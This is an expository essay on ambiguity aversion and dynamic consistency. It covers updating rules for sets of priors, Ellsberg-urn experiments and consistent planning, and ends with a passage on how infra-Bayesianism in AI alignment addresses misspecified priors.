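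So an agent who held any single distribution in the credal set would stick to her plan. The reversal comes from taking the minimum, since the distribution that is worst for a whole plan need not be the worst for the part that remains. An agent who used Bewley's unanimity rule with the same set would not reverse a strict preference here, because she could not rank the two plans before the announcement or the two colours after it. Beissner and Zierhut (2022) prove more generally, in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, that prior-by-prior updating is the only rule that guarantees dynamic consistency for Bewley's agents.

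### Would another updating rule help?

In Savage's theory, an agent's preferences after an observation follow from her preferences before it. We can find out whether she would choose *f* or *g* after learning that an event has happened by giving both options the same payoff outside the event and asking which she prefers now. Under the sure-thing principle, her answer doesn't depend on the size of that shared payoff. Pires (2002), in *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, points out that this method fails when the principle does, because her answer then depends on the shared payoff. In the urn, if yellow pays *h*, the red plan is worth 1/3 and the black plan is worth 2*h*/3, so she plans to bet on red when *h* is below 1/2 and on black when it is above.

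The main alternative to prior-by-prior updating is the maximum-likelihood rule, which keeps only the distributions that gave the observed event its highest probability and applies Bayes' rule to those. "Not yellow" is most likely when the urn has no yellow balls, so the rule keeps only *p* = 2/3. Black then has probability 2/3 and red has 1/3, and the agent says "black" as she planned. But she also says "black" in the version where yellow pays 0, for which she had planned red, so the reversal now occurs in that version instead. Gilboa and Schmeidler, who axiomatized the rule in 1993, derived it by assigning the best possible prize to the outcomes that have been ruled out, which explains why it matches her plan when yellow pays 1.

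Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, objects to both rules. Prior-by-prior updating treats an expert whose forecast made the news very unlikely as seriously as one who expected it, while maximum likelihood ignores every expert except the best predictor. His compromise keeps each distribution that gave the news at least a fraction ρ of the highest probability any distribution gave it. For the urn, the agent says "red" if ρ is below 1/2 and "black" if it is above. This is a more sensible way to learn from the announcement, but it cannot remove the conflict, because the set she ends up with still doesn't depend on what yellow would have paid.

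Pires defends keeping every distribution. She argues that an agent cautious enough to use maxmin would not discard one unless she was sure it was wrong. Her theorem derives the rule from a weak axiom linking preferences before and after the news. If the agent, having learned that an event happened, considers an act exactly as good as a sure amount *y*, then beforehand she must be indifferent between *y* and a plan that gives the act if the event happens and *y* if it doesn't. The red bet satisfies this axiom, since it is worth 1/3 after "not yellow", and a plan that pays 1/3 on yellow and otherwise bets on red is also worth 1/3 at the start. The axiom does not constrain a plan that pays 1 on yellow, so the reversal can still occur.

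### A signal about a fair coin

Information can also make a known probability unknown. Someone tosses a fair coin and hides the result from an agent. The agent also knows nothing about *E*, an event independent of the toss, so its probability *q* could be anything from 0 to 1. She then learns whether "heads" and *E* agree, meaning both are true or both are false.

The probability that they agree is ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*) = 1/2, whatever *q* is. The probability that they agree and the coin shows heads is ½*q*. By Bayes' rule,

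P(heads, given that they agree) = *q*, and P(heads, given that they disagree) = 1 − *q*.

Before the signal, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. Afterwards, whichever answer she gets, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. A probability dilates when it becomes less precise whatever is observed. The probability of red in the urn example does not dilate, because the announcement "yellow" would have set it at exactly 0.

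The maximum-likelihood rule does not help with the coin, because every value of *q* gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so the rule discards none of them.

The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise belief. In his version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, someone takes a proposition and its negation, writes the true one on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side, and paints over the coin so that nobody can see which side is heads. The coin lands with the proposition showing. If you know nothing about the proposition, seeing it seems to tell you nothing about whether the coin landed heads. White also appeals to the reflection principle, which says that an agent's present belief should match what she expects to believe later. The agent knows that her probability for heads will soon range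 from 0 to 1, so the principle seems to require that it already does.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks, because the signal is irrelevant to heads only if *q* is exactly 1/2. Someone certain of *E* would learn from "agree" that the coin landed heads, and someone certain that *E* was false would learn that it landed tails. An agent who rules out neither view cannot treat the signal as irrelevant. The usual reply to the second complaint is that a belief is the whole set of distributions, not just the interval of probabilities for heads. Each distribution in the set satisfies the reflection principle, because its probabilities for heads after the two answers, *q* and 1 − *q*, average to 1/2. The sets that follow the two answers also differ, even though their intervals for heads are the same.

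This reply doesn't help someone deciding whether to bet on heads. The maxmin rule values that bet by the lower end of the interval, which is 0 after either answer.

Suppose she can choose between a bet on heads that pays 1 and a sure 0.4. Without the signal, she takes the bet, which is worth 0.5 to her. After either signal, the bet is worth 0 to her, so she takes the sure 0.4. If she foresees this, she would pay up to 0.1 to avoid the signal.

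An expected utility maximizer would never pay to avoid free information that affects only her own decision. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such information cannot lower her expected utility, since she can always ignore it. If *q* were known to be 0.8, she would bet on heads after "agree", take the sure 0.4 after "disagree", and expect 0.6. If *q* were known to be between 0.4 and 0.6, she would bet on heads in both cases and expect 0.5, as she would without the signal. No value of *q* makes the signal harmful to someone who uses it well, but the maxmin agent wants to avoid it because of how she will choose after hearing it.

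The effect depends on how wide the set is. If she were confident that *q* lay between 0.45 and 0.55, heads would be worth at least 0.45 after either answer, and she would keep the bet. She would still give it up for a sure 0.46, so a narrower set reduces how much she would pay to avoid the information but does not remove her aversion to it.

It is hard to avoid both dilation and reversal even under Bewley's rule, which doesn't rank options by their minimum expected utility. Beissner and Zierhut show that, for Bewley's agents with arbitrary sets of priors, no updating rule consistent with Bayes' law guarantees both dynamic consistency and a condition that stops new information from creating new ambiguity.

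### Experiments

In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) gave almost exactly the urn problem to 90 people in Mannheim, nearly all students. The urn had 10 yellow balls and 20 that were blue or green in unknown proportion, and each winning bet paid €4. Subjects answered Ellsberg's two questions, then answered them again assuming the ball was not green. The researchers excluded six people who reported no confidence in at least one choice, because they might have been indifferent.

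Of the remaining 84, 46 were ambiguity averse, 32 neutral and 6 ambiguity loving. The ambiguity-averse subjects could not satisfy both principles, and they divided as follows:

| Ambiguity-averse subjects | Number |
|---|---|
| Kept consequentialism, gave up dynamic consistency | 35 |
| Kept dynamic consistency, gave up consequentialism | 6 |
| Gave up both | 5 |

Part of this gap comes from the design, since random answers would satisfy consequentialism half the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time. But among everyone who was not ambiguity neutral, 79% satisfied consequentialism, well above chance, and 12% satisfied dynamic consistency, which is below chance. Prior-by-prior updating also fitted the ambiguity-averse subjects much better than maximum likelihood did, by 83% to 17%. Eleven of the 32 people who looked like expected utility maximizers in Ellsberg's original questions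 broke at least one principle in the later ones, which is awkward for the standard theory.

These subjects had to imagine the information, but in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020), 157 people in Rotterdam actually received it. A bag held 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow, with the same unknown mix in both halves. Subjects first chose one colour to win if the card was odd and one to win if it was even. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even wins on exactly 67 of the 200 cards whatever the mix, while choosing red for both wins on 66. Subjects then learned whether the card was odd or even and chose again. Learning this removed the hedge and left them with an ordinary Ellsberg bet on one colour.

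The version accepted for publication, *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism*, classes 51 subjects as ambiguity averse, of whom 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Among the 66 ambiguity-neutral subjects, 21% violated each. The reversal is clearest among the 22 averse subjects who found a hedge, 17 of whom switched to red once they knew whether the card was odd or even.

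Many subjects never found the hedge. Across the whole sample, 43 people chose red for both halves, which wins on one card fewer and is no more certain. Nineteen averse subjects appeared to satisfy both principles, but 18 of them had chosen red for both halves and so had no hedge to abandon. The mistake cost about 5 cents, so subjects may not have given the choice much thought.

Neither experiment could show whether people foresee their own reversals, and in Rotterdam the subjects did not know that they would choose again. Georgalos studied this question by giving 58 subjects 60 allocation problems each. A transparent blower kept 20 balls of three colours moving too fast to count. Subjects divided tokens among the colours, learned one colour that had not come up, lost the tokens they had put on it, and could then reallocate the rest. Georgalos fitted four models to each person's choices. One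 was expected utility, and the other three were naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. A naive agent plans as if she will not change her mind, and then does. A sophisticated agent expects the change and plans around it. A resolute agent carries out her original plan.

At the 1% significance level, expected utility best described 48% of the subjects. Another 31% were sophisticated, 16% naive and 5% resolute. These proportions depend on the statistical test. Under one common criterion, the shares are only 31% for expected utility and 41% for sophistication. The method also assumes a particular utility function and form of ambiguity attitude (Hurwicz's weighting of best and worst cases). The share of resolute subjects is more stable, at about 5% under all the criteria that correct for the number of parameters. Payment may also matter, since *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, an experiment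 by Caferra, Hey and colleagues with similar types, found slightly more short-sighted behaviour when the stakes were hypothetical.

The evidence on dilation, however, does not support the standard prediction for ambiguity-averse people. Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, had people bet on an urn with known odds and then gave them a message about the result. A draw from an Ellsberg urn determined whether the message was true. This has the same structure as the coin example, with "the message is true" in place of *E*. Standard models predict that ambiguity-averse people will value the bet less after the message and ambiguity-seeking people will value it more. The ambiguity-seeking subjects did value it substantially more, but the ambiguity-averse subjects did not change their valuations.

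If ambiguity-averse people don't value the bet less after the message, they have no reason to pay to avoid the message. They may have ignored it because they could not judge its reliability, but not everyone ignores such messages, since the ambiguity-seeking subjects reacted strongly. Shishkin and Ortoleva also found sizable reactions when people bet on urns with unknown odds. Overall, the experiments support the reversal as a description of behaviour much better than they support aversion to information, at least in the form that prior-by-prior updating predicts.

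### Is the reversal irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein saw the behaviour of ambiguity-averse agents over time as a reason to reject the models. The urn example shows why they object to every way of handling the reversal. A naive agent buys and sells tickets until she is certainly worse off. A sophisticated agent avoids that, but would pay up to 1/3 to answer before the announcement, and up to 0.1 not to hear about the coin. An agent who gives up consequentialism can keep to her plan, but then says "black" if yellow would have paid 1 and "red" if it would have paid 0. Her choice between the two bets depends on a prize she can no longer win, which Al-Najjar and Weinstein compared to the sunk-cost fallacy.

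Marciano Siniscalchi replied in 2009 that such behaviour need not be irrational. His earlier paper *Bayesian Updating for General Maxmin Expected Utility Preferences* (2001) shows the basis for this view. It describes dynamic consistency as the counterpart over time of the sure-thing principle, since both require the agent to value what happens in one event separately from what happens in another. Ellsberg's subjects reject that separation in a single choice, because the value of black depends on whether yellow also wins. It would be strange if they accepted it as soon as an announcement came between the plan and the bet. Someone who already finds Ellsberg's choices reasonable therefore learns little from the reversals they lead to.

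Siniscalchi also developed a theory of how such an agent should plan, called consistent planning. The agent works backwards from her last decision, predicts what she will choose there, and picks the best plan among those she will actually carry out. The dealer cannot exploit her, because she knows she would exchange black for red later and so refuses to pay for black now. It also makes sense for her to pay to choose early, because this buys a commitment that she cannot make on her own.

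This answers the charge that she is confused or exploitable, but she still pays 0.1 to avoid the signal. Someone who pays to keep a temptation out of reach usually thinks that her later self would choose badly. The agent with the coin can't give that reason, because her later self has the same tastes, the same rule and more information. Consistent planning shows that the payment is sensible given how she would choose if she heard the signal. Al-Najjar and Weinstein disputed whether she should choose that way.

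The case for reversing the plan is stronger when somebody may have rigged the urn. Georgalos cites a game-theoretic analysis by Ozdenoren and Peck in which a player who is suspicious about the urn's contents rationally departs from the plan. The announcement can change what the player should fear from an opponent, so a plan that was safe before the announcement may no longer be safe. This defence does not apply to an urn that nobody has tampered with.

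## How economists restored consistency over time, and at what price

The agent in the urn game would never reverse a plan if the worst distribution for the whole plan were always the worst for the remaining part too. Economists can guarantee this by restricting which sets of priors an agent may have.

### Sets of priors that fit the order of the news

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, worked out which sets have this property. Their agent knows in advance what she will learn and in what order, and she values a plan by working backwards from the end. At each stage she needs only a set of one-step-ahead beliefs, which are probabilities for the next piece of news. The value of a plan *h* at time *t* is

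*Vₜ*(*h*) = the minimum, over the one-step-ahead beliefs, of the expectation of *u*(*hₜ*) + β*Vₜ₊₁*(*h*),

where *hₜ* is what the plan pays at time *t*, *u* gives its utility and β is a discount factor. If the plan pays only at the end and delay costs nothing, today's value is the lowest expectation of tomorrow's value.

In the version of the urn game where yellow wins, a guess of red is worth 1/3 after "not yellow", and a guess of black is worth 0. After "yellow", the agent wins regardless of her plan. The lowest probability of yellow is 0, so one step earlier the red plan is worth 1/3 and the black plan is worth 0. She therefore plans to say "red", and she still says it after "not yellow".

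An ordinary maxmin agent makes the same choices if her set of priors is rectangular, meaning that it contains every combination of its own marginal and conditional probabilities. In the urn, the marginal is the probability of "not yellow", and the conditional is the probability of red given "not yellow". The original set is not rectangular, because both numbers depend on the same *p*. To make it rectangular, take the marginal from an urn where black has probability *p*′ and the conditional from an urn where black has probability *p*. Red then has probability

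(1/3 + *p*′) × (1/3) / (1/3 + *p*).

If *p* and *p*′ are equal, this is 1/3. If each can independently be anything from 0 to 2/3, it ranges from 1/9 to 1. To get 1/9, we combine the marginal from an urn with no black balls and the conditional from an urn with 60 black balls, and no single urn has both.

| Bet | Lowest probability, original set | Lowest probability, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
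| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

With the enlarged set, the agent still prefers red to black but now prefers red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow, the opposite of what most of Ellsberg's respondents chose. She also no longer treats the chance of red as 1 in 3, although 30 of the 90 balls are red, and would exchange a bet on red for a known 1-in-8 chance of the same prize.

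A narrower set makes the loss smaller but does not prevent it. In Epstein and Schneider's example, the probability of black lies between 1/6 and 1/2. Enlarging the set lowers the minimum probability of black-or-yellow from 2/3 to 4/9, while the minimum for red-or-yellow stays at 1/2. Epstein and Schneider concluded that ambiguity can make dynamic consistency problematic in some settings, and did not recommend the enlarged set for this urn.

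Epstein and Schneider prove that if an agent follows the maxmin axioms at every stage and considers only what can still happen, then under some standard assumptions she is dynamically consistent exactly when her set of priors is rectangular and she updates each prior separately. The enlarged set is the smallest rectangular set containing the original, so no other choice of set would avoid the problem.

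Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent learns first. If she first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular, because every distribution in it gives red a probability of 1/3. So her probability for red is exactly 1/3 if she will learn whether the ball is red, but can be anything from 1/9 to 1 if she will learn whether it is yellow. Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws an agent considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, which also reflects her backward reasoning. This distinction explains why the set depends on the news, but it makes the set of priors even less a description of her beliefs.

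The same drawback appears in the example of the coin with the ambiguous signal. In the rectangular set, the probability *q* after "agree" need not equal the probability *q*′ after "disagree", so heads has probability ½*q* + ½(1 − *q*′), which can range from 0 to 1. The agent therefore values a bet on a fair coin at 0 before she hears the signal, and she takes the sure 0.4 from the start. She no longer changes her mind, but only because she is already as pessimistic before the signal as she would be after it. The model takes the information she will receive as given, so it can't be used to work out whether she would pay to avoid the signal.

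Rectangular sets are much more natural when beliefs concern one step at a time. In an example from Epstein and Schneider, a number rises or falls by one each period. Whatever has happened so far, the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in some interval, say from 0.4 to 0.6. Her set is rectangular by construction, and no Ellsberg-like intuition conflicts with it. Epstein and Schneider argue that many models in macroeconomics and finance have this structure.

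But such an agent allows the chance of a rise to change from one period to the next. Someone who thinks that a single unknown chance *q* governs every period has a different set, in which two successive moves in the same direction have probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below 1/2. The agent with the rectangular set values a bet on two such moves at 0.4. To be consistent over time, that agent has to disregard any knowledge that the same chance applies in both periods.

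Wang (2003), in *Conditional preferences and updating*, instead has the agent rank schedules of payments together with schedules of information. As Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) point out in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, this gives up reduction, the principle that an agent cares only about what a bet pays in each state and not about the stages in which she learns the state. Without reduction, she can prefer black-or-yellow when nobody will make an announcement and plan to say "red" when somebody will. The drawback is that she may pay to avoid news even when she has no decision left to make. Suppose she holds a ticket on black-or-yellow and values it by working backwards, using the one-step-ahead beliefs from the original set. The ticket is worth 2/3 if she learns the colour all at once and 0 if she first hears whether the ball is yellow, so she would pay up to 2/3 to avoid hearing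 that first.

### A fixed payment in the ruled-out event

Other economists kept the original set and changed how the agent updates it. Without the sure-thing principle, her ranking of options inside an event depends on what she would have received outside it, even when that is the same for every option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 work on updating therefore uses a reference act to fix what she would have received. After an event, she ranks options as she would have ranked them beforehand if the reference act determined what she received outside the event. Infra-Bayesian updating, covered later, is equivalent to this rule.

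In the urn game, the reference act sets an imaginary payment for yellow. If that payment is the best possible prize, the worst urn for any guess is the one with the fewest yellow balls. That urn also makes "not yellow" most likely, so the agent's update matches the maximum-likelihood rule.

If the imaginary payment is the worst possible outcome, then whatever she guesses, the worst urn is the one with the most yellow balls, and so no black ones. When she hears "not yellow", she becomes certain that the ball is red, even though the urn might hold 60 black balls.

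Payments between these extremes cause a different problem for agents who follow Choquet expected utility, the model that replaces probabilities with a capacity. Wang reports Gilboa and Schmeidler's result that such an agent can follow the same model after updating only if her reference act pays either the highest or the lowest possible amount outside the event. Pires credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with axiomatizing the Dempster–Shafer rule, a standard method for updating one class of lower probabilities. This rule corresponds to the highest payment, and it coincides with maximum likelihood for agents who fit both the Choquet and maxmin models.

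A fixed reference act prevents the reversal only when the imaginary payment leads to the same choice as the real one. The agent still satisfies consequentialism, because the imaginary payment is the same whatever yellow would really have paid.

More recent work has looked for better rules of this kind, in which an agent's new beliefs don't depend on the prizes she has missed. *Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) proposes that an agent who receives new information should keep the conditional beliefs she is more confident in and give up only those she is less confident in. Prior-by-prior and maximum-likelihood updating are special cases of this rule, which is meant to avoid their difficulties with complete ignorance. Under either of them, an agent who starts with every possible distribution ends up with every possible distribution over whatever the information hasn't ruled out.

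*Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* (2025) describes an agent who ranks options by one benchmark prior but also has a set of other plausible priors. When news arrives, she uses maximum likelihood to revise the benchmark within that set, keeping her behaviour as dynamically consistent as possible, and then applies Bayes' rule. The model can explain most of the common biases in reasoning about probabilities. It explains less of how people choose in Ellsberg's bets, because the agent ranks options by a single prior before any news arrives.

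### Updating that depends on the plan

If the reference act is the agent's own plan, she will always carry it out, because she still ranks her remaining options as she did when she planned. Mark Machina proposed a rule of this kind in 1989 for gambles with known odds, and he and Schmeidler later adapted it to subjective beliefs. The rule works badly for maxmin agents. Hanany and Klibanoff show that if such an agent always used it, her preferences after the news would sometimes not be maxmin for any set of priors.

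They replaced it with a weaker requirement. Once an event has happened, the planned option must still be among the best of the available options that would have paid the same as the plan if the event had not happened. They proved that a maxmin agent with any set of priors can meet this requirement after any event to which every prior gives a positive probability.

To meet it, she applies Bayes' rule to only some of her priors. She starts from a prior under which the planned option is still best after the event. She keeps that prior, and can also keep any others under which the planned option does at least as well. For the urn, the rule that keeps as many priors as possible gives the following results:

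| | If yellow would have paid 0 | If yellow would have paid 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Red | Black |
| Black balls in the urns she still considers | 0 to 30 | 30 to 60 |
| Value of red after "not yellow" | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Value of black after "not yellow" | 0 | 1/2 |

This agent makes both of Ellsberg's majority choices and never reverses a plan, but her beliefs about the urn depend on a prize she can no longer win. Two agents who start with the same beliefs and hear the same announcement can end up disagreeing about how many black balls there are, because only one of them would have been paid if the ball were yellow.

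In this example, she could avoid the dependence by considering only an urn with 30 black balls, which supports both plans. Hanany and Klibanoff show that this fails if she has more options. Suppose she can take a sure 0.6 after "not yellow" instead of guessing a colour. Her best plan is unchanged in both versions, but to carry it out she must now believe that the urn holds at most 20 black balls if yellow would have paid 0, and at least 45 if it would have paid 1. Her beliefs then also depend on an offer that she never meant to accept. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no rule can satisfy their requirement for all maxmin agents, leave them with maxmin preferences and ignore which options were available. A rule that meets the first two conditions can, however, ignore any option that is worse than another available one in every remaining state.

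Their impossibility results apply only to stronger versions of dynamic consistency. A maxmin agent cannot always preserve her full ranking of the available options, or her preference for the plan over options that were never available. She also cannot always keep a strict preference strict.

An example adapted from theirs shows why strict preferences can fail. Yellow yields 1 unit of utility, and the agent divides 3 units between red and black, with at least 1 on red. Her best plan is to put 2 on red and 1 on black, because black and yellow then yield the same amount and their proportions don't matter. Once she learns "not yellow", matching black to yellow no longer helps. If her lowest probability for red is above 1/2, she wants to put everything on red, and if it is below 1/2, she wants to even out the two amounts. She is willing to keep the plan only if that probability is exactly 1/2,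 and then she is indifferent between the plan and any other division with at least 1.5 on red.

If a set of priors is rectangular for the news she receives, the rules that keep as many priors as possible reduce to ordinary prior-by-prior updating. They therefore agree with Epstein and Schneider's model wherever it applies, and they also cover cases outside it, such as the urn.

In *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (2008), Hanany and Klibanoff extended the approach to other models, including variational preferences and the smooth ambiguity model. In one of their examples, put into the colours used here, the urn holds either 20 or 40 black balls, and the agent first considers these equally likely. After she learns that the ball drawn is not yellow, Bayes' rule gives the urn with 20 black balls a probability of 0.42. Their rule gives it a weight of 0.46 if yellow would have paid nothing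 and 0.38 if yellow would have paid the prize. Her beliefs still depend on the missed prize, but this is easier to accept here because the prize shifts them by a few percentage points and doesn't rule out either urn.

### Machina's case against consequentialism

Machina argued for giving up consequentialism, the principle that someone partway through a decision tree should choose as if the branches that can no longer happen had never existed. An expected utility maximizer loses nothing by following this principle, because she values each branch of a gamble separately. Someone who rejects expected utility may value a gamble as a whole, and what she would have received on other branches is then part of her reason for choosing it. Following consequentialism would in effect make her value the branches separately, which she has already declined to do. On this view, an argument that uses consequentialism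 to show that she is inconsistent begs the question.

The argument also applies to the urn, where black was a good guess because yellow also won. Hanany and Klibanoff add that an agent who had to choose an updating rule in advance would want a dynamically consistent one, because no other rule serves her original preferences better.

The usual objection to Hanany and Klibanoff's rules is Al-Najjar and Weinstein's comparison with the sunk-cost fallacy, which is only partly fair. People who fall for sunk costs often continue with a project when all the evidence favours stopping. Under the rules, the planned guess is always best under at least one distribution that the evidence leaves open. Once the ball is known not to be yellow, red is more likely in some of the possible urns and black in others. The evidence therefore doesn't determine the better guess, and using the missed prize to choose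 doesn't override it.

The harder problem is deciding how much of the past should count. The agent's "original" plan in the urn game was not her first decision, and she had missed other prizes before it. If missed prizes matter, she needs a reason to start counting them at this game, and her choices may change if she starts earlier. An agent who satisfies consequentialism can forget how she reached her present position, but to predict the plan-dependent agent, an observer must know which options she once had, which one she chose and what it would have paid.

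The approach has little support as a description of how people behave. Most of the ambiguity-averse subjects in the Mannheim experiment kept consequentialism and gave up dynamic consistency. This counts against using plan-dependent rules to predict behaviour, but it does not refute Machina, who was arguing about which principle is reasonable.

### Planning around the reversal

In the 1950s, Robert Strotz introduced consistent planning, in which an agent foresees her own reversals and plans around them. Economists usually present it as a game between one person's successive selves. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, derived it instead from assumptions about one person's preferences over decision trees. The main assumption is a weakened form of dynamic consistency. Roughly, she does not value a tree more because it contains an option she knows she will reject when she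 reaches it. The approach works with any attitude to ambiguity and any updating rule, so an economist can combine it with maxmin and prior-by-prior updating without enlarging the set of priors.

A consistent planner has to weigh the value of information against the value of commitment. In the coin example, where she can bet on heads or take a sure 0.4, suppose she knows that *q*, the probability of *E*, is at least *a*, where *a* is 0.4 or more. She will bet after "agree" and take the 0.4 after "disagree", so hearing the signal is worth

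½*a* + ½ × 0.4.

Without the signal, she bets on heads and expects 0.5. If *a* is 0.8, hearing the signal raises this to 0.6, so she would pay up to 0.1 to hear it. If *a* is 0.5, hearing it lowers this to 0.45, so she would pay up to 0.05 to avoid it. The signal is informative about the coin in both cases, but when *a* is 0.5 it also leads her to give up a bet that she would have liked to keep.

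Hanany and Klibanoff object that no method that works backwards can produce Ellsberg's majority choices in the urn game. A consistent planner and an agent with the enlarged rectangular set both choose "red", whether yellow would have paid 0 or 1. But when yellow pays 1, the planner would give up as much as 1/3 to commit to "black", because she still considers that plan better, while the agent with the enlarged set would pay nothing to commit because she no longer prefers it.

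### Leaving options unranked

An agent who follows Bewley's unanimity rule never reverses a preference when she updates prior by prior on an event, because two plans that differ only inside that event keep the same ranking under every distribution in her set. In the urn game, however, she has no preference to reverse, since "black" is better under some distributions and "red" under others. She then follows Bewley's status quo rule and keeps whichever colour she had planned.

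She also needs the status quo rule for protection. If she were willing to make any trade that she couldn't show to be a mistake, she might trade a ticket on red for a ticket on black, and then trade that for a ticket on red with a small fee attached. She couldn't rank the two tickets in either trade, yet she would end up with something clearly worse than the ticket she started with.

Faro and Lefort (2019), in *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality*, studied the choices such an agent has to make after the news. They used the two rankings described earlier, Bewley's rule for the preferences she can justify to others and a complete ranking for the choices she has to make anyway. Two axioms connect the justified ranking before an event to the complete ranking after it. First, if she can show beforehand that replacing *g* with *f* inside the event would do no harm, she must like *f* at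 least as much as *g* once the event has happened. Second, she must prefer a sure amount *x* to *f* after the event, unless she could show beforehand that a plan paying *f* inside the event and *x* outside it was at least as good as *x*.

With the usual conditions on each ranking, these axioms imply that after the event she follows maxmin with her set of priors updated prior by prior. Faro and Lefort thus derive that an agent's preferences after the news satisfy the maxmin axioms, which Pires had to assume. Their agent is dynamically consistent in the preferences she can justify, and they argue that she need not be consistent in the others. But she cannot justify her preference in any of the urn game's choices, so the reversal remains if she follows maxmin both before and after the announcement.

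## How sets of probabilities entered alignment theory

Infra-Bayesianism, unlike the economists' models, began as an answer to a problem in learning theory. Proofs that a learning agent will do well usually assume that one of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, wanted guarantees for agents that cannot have such a hypothesis.

### Realizability

A Bayesian agent starts with a collection of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to everything the agent might observe, and a prior that weights them. The setting is realizable if the true environment is one of these hypotheses and has a weight above zero. In that case, if the agent keeps to one policy (a complete plan for what to do after every possible history), its predictions eventually come close to the true probabilities, however small the weight was. Brittany Gelb (2025) cites this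 result, a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*.

If the prior gives the true environment no weight, it is misspecified and the theorem no longer applies. In one of Gelb's examples, a learner watches coin tosses and assumes that each has the same unknown chance of heads, with all chances equally likely at first. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, it gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If heads and tails strictly alternate, the estimate settles at 1/2, which is the correct proportion even though the learner misses the pattern. Suppose instead that the tosses come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After seven tosses, five of them heads, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight tosses are all tails. At the end of every run, it gives a probability of about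 2/3 to the side that is about to stop coming up, and that probability doesn't fall below 1/2 until about a third of the way through the next run. More data does not help, because the runs keep getting longer.

Adding the doubling pattern to the hypotheses would fix this case. The more ambitious claim is that an agent's hypotheses will always leave out something about the real world. The agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be simpler than the agent, while the world contains the agent itself and perhaps larger agents. Kosoy also argued, in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, that nobody can reliably predict what you will do and tell you the prediction, because you might then do the opposite.

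The same difficulty arises in games. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against every member of the class may not itself be a member. If Bob uses one outside the class, Alice faces an opponent she ruled out.

A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner can identify a process without being able to simulate it. Suppose an unknown function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a group of points that are all joined to each other) or the size of its largest independent set (a group in which no two points are joined). No known method computes either number efficiently for large graphs in general. But one query identifies the function, because a graph of *n* points that are all joined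 has a largest clique of size *n* and a largest independent set of size 1. Someone replied in the discussion that this was true but that such cases are contrived, and that it is very unlikely anyone could specify a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. This is a convincing prediction about the agents people could build, but it doesn't prove that no agent could learn its world.

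### Betting against a predictor

Gelb uses a betting game to show how a misspecified prior can cost a Bayesian money. Omega, an agent that is very good at predicting others, has two yes-or-no questions. Bob, the Bayesian, considers all four combinations of answers equally likely. Omega asks him one of the questions, and he can bet on yes or no, or decline. A correct bet earns $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

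Bob is a Bayesian, so he has one joint distribution over the true answers and the question that Omega will ask. He also assumes that his bet does not influence the truth. Whatever his distribution is, once he hears the question, either yes or no must have a probability of at least 1/2. Betting on that answer has an expected gain of at least 5 cents, so he always bets. But Omega has predicted his bet on each question, and asks one that he will get wrong if there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his expected payoff is

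¼ × $1.10 − ¾ × $1 = −$0.475.

Suspicion alone does not protect the bettor. If he suspects that the answer to any question Omega asks is probably no, he will bet on no, and Omega will have foreseen that too.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian in the example, also considers the four combinations equally likely, but her credal set contains a distribution for every way Omega might choose the question. If she plans to bet on yes both times, the worst distribution is one in which Omega asks a question with the answer no whenever it can, and her expected payoff is −$0.475. If she plans to bet on only one of the questions, Omega might ask it only when she would be wrong, and her expected payoff is −$0.50. Declining is worth $0, so she declines. Bob would not decline under any single distribution in her set, because under each one some bet has a positive expected payoff.

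Gelb calls Bob's losses a Dutch book, a series of bets that look fair but together guarantee a loss. This stretches the term, because Omega knows things that Bob doesn't, and Bob still wins a quarter of the rounds. The game is more persuasive as an example of misspecification, because Bob's hypotheses all treat his choice of bet as unrelated to whether it is correct, which is false in this game. Gelb acknowledges that Bob could drop that assumption and accept an odd causal structure. A Bayesian who gave that structure some weight could learn to decline the bets. Ingrid's caution also costs her 5 cents a round if Omega in fact picks questions at random.

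### Hypotheses that cover part of the world

Kosoy's remedy was to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. She and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, set out the theory in 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* gives the example "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding credal set contains every distribution over bit sequences under which the even-numbered bits are 0 with certainty. It doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits, so they may follow a pattern too complex for the agent to compute, or no pattern at all.

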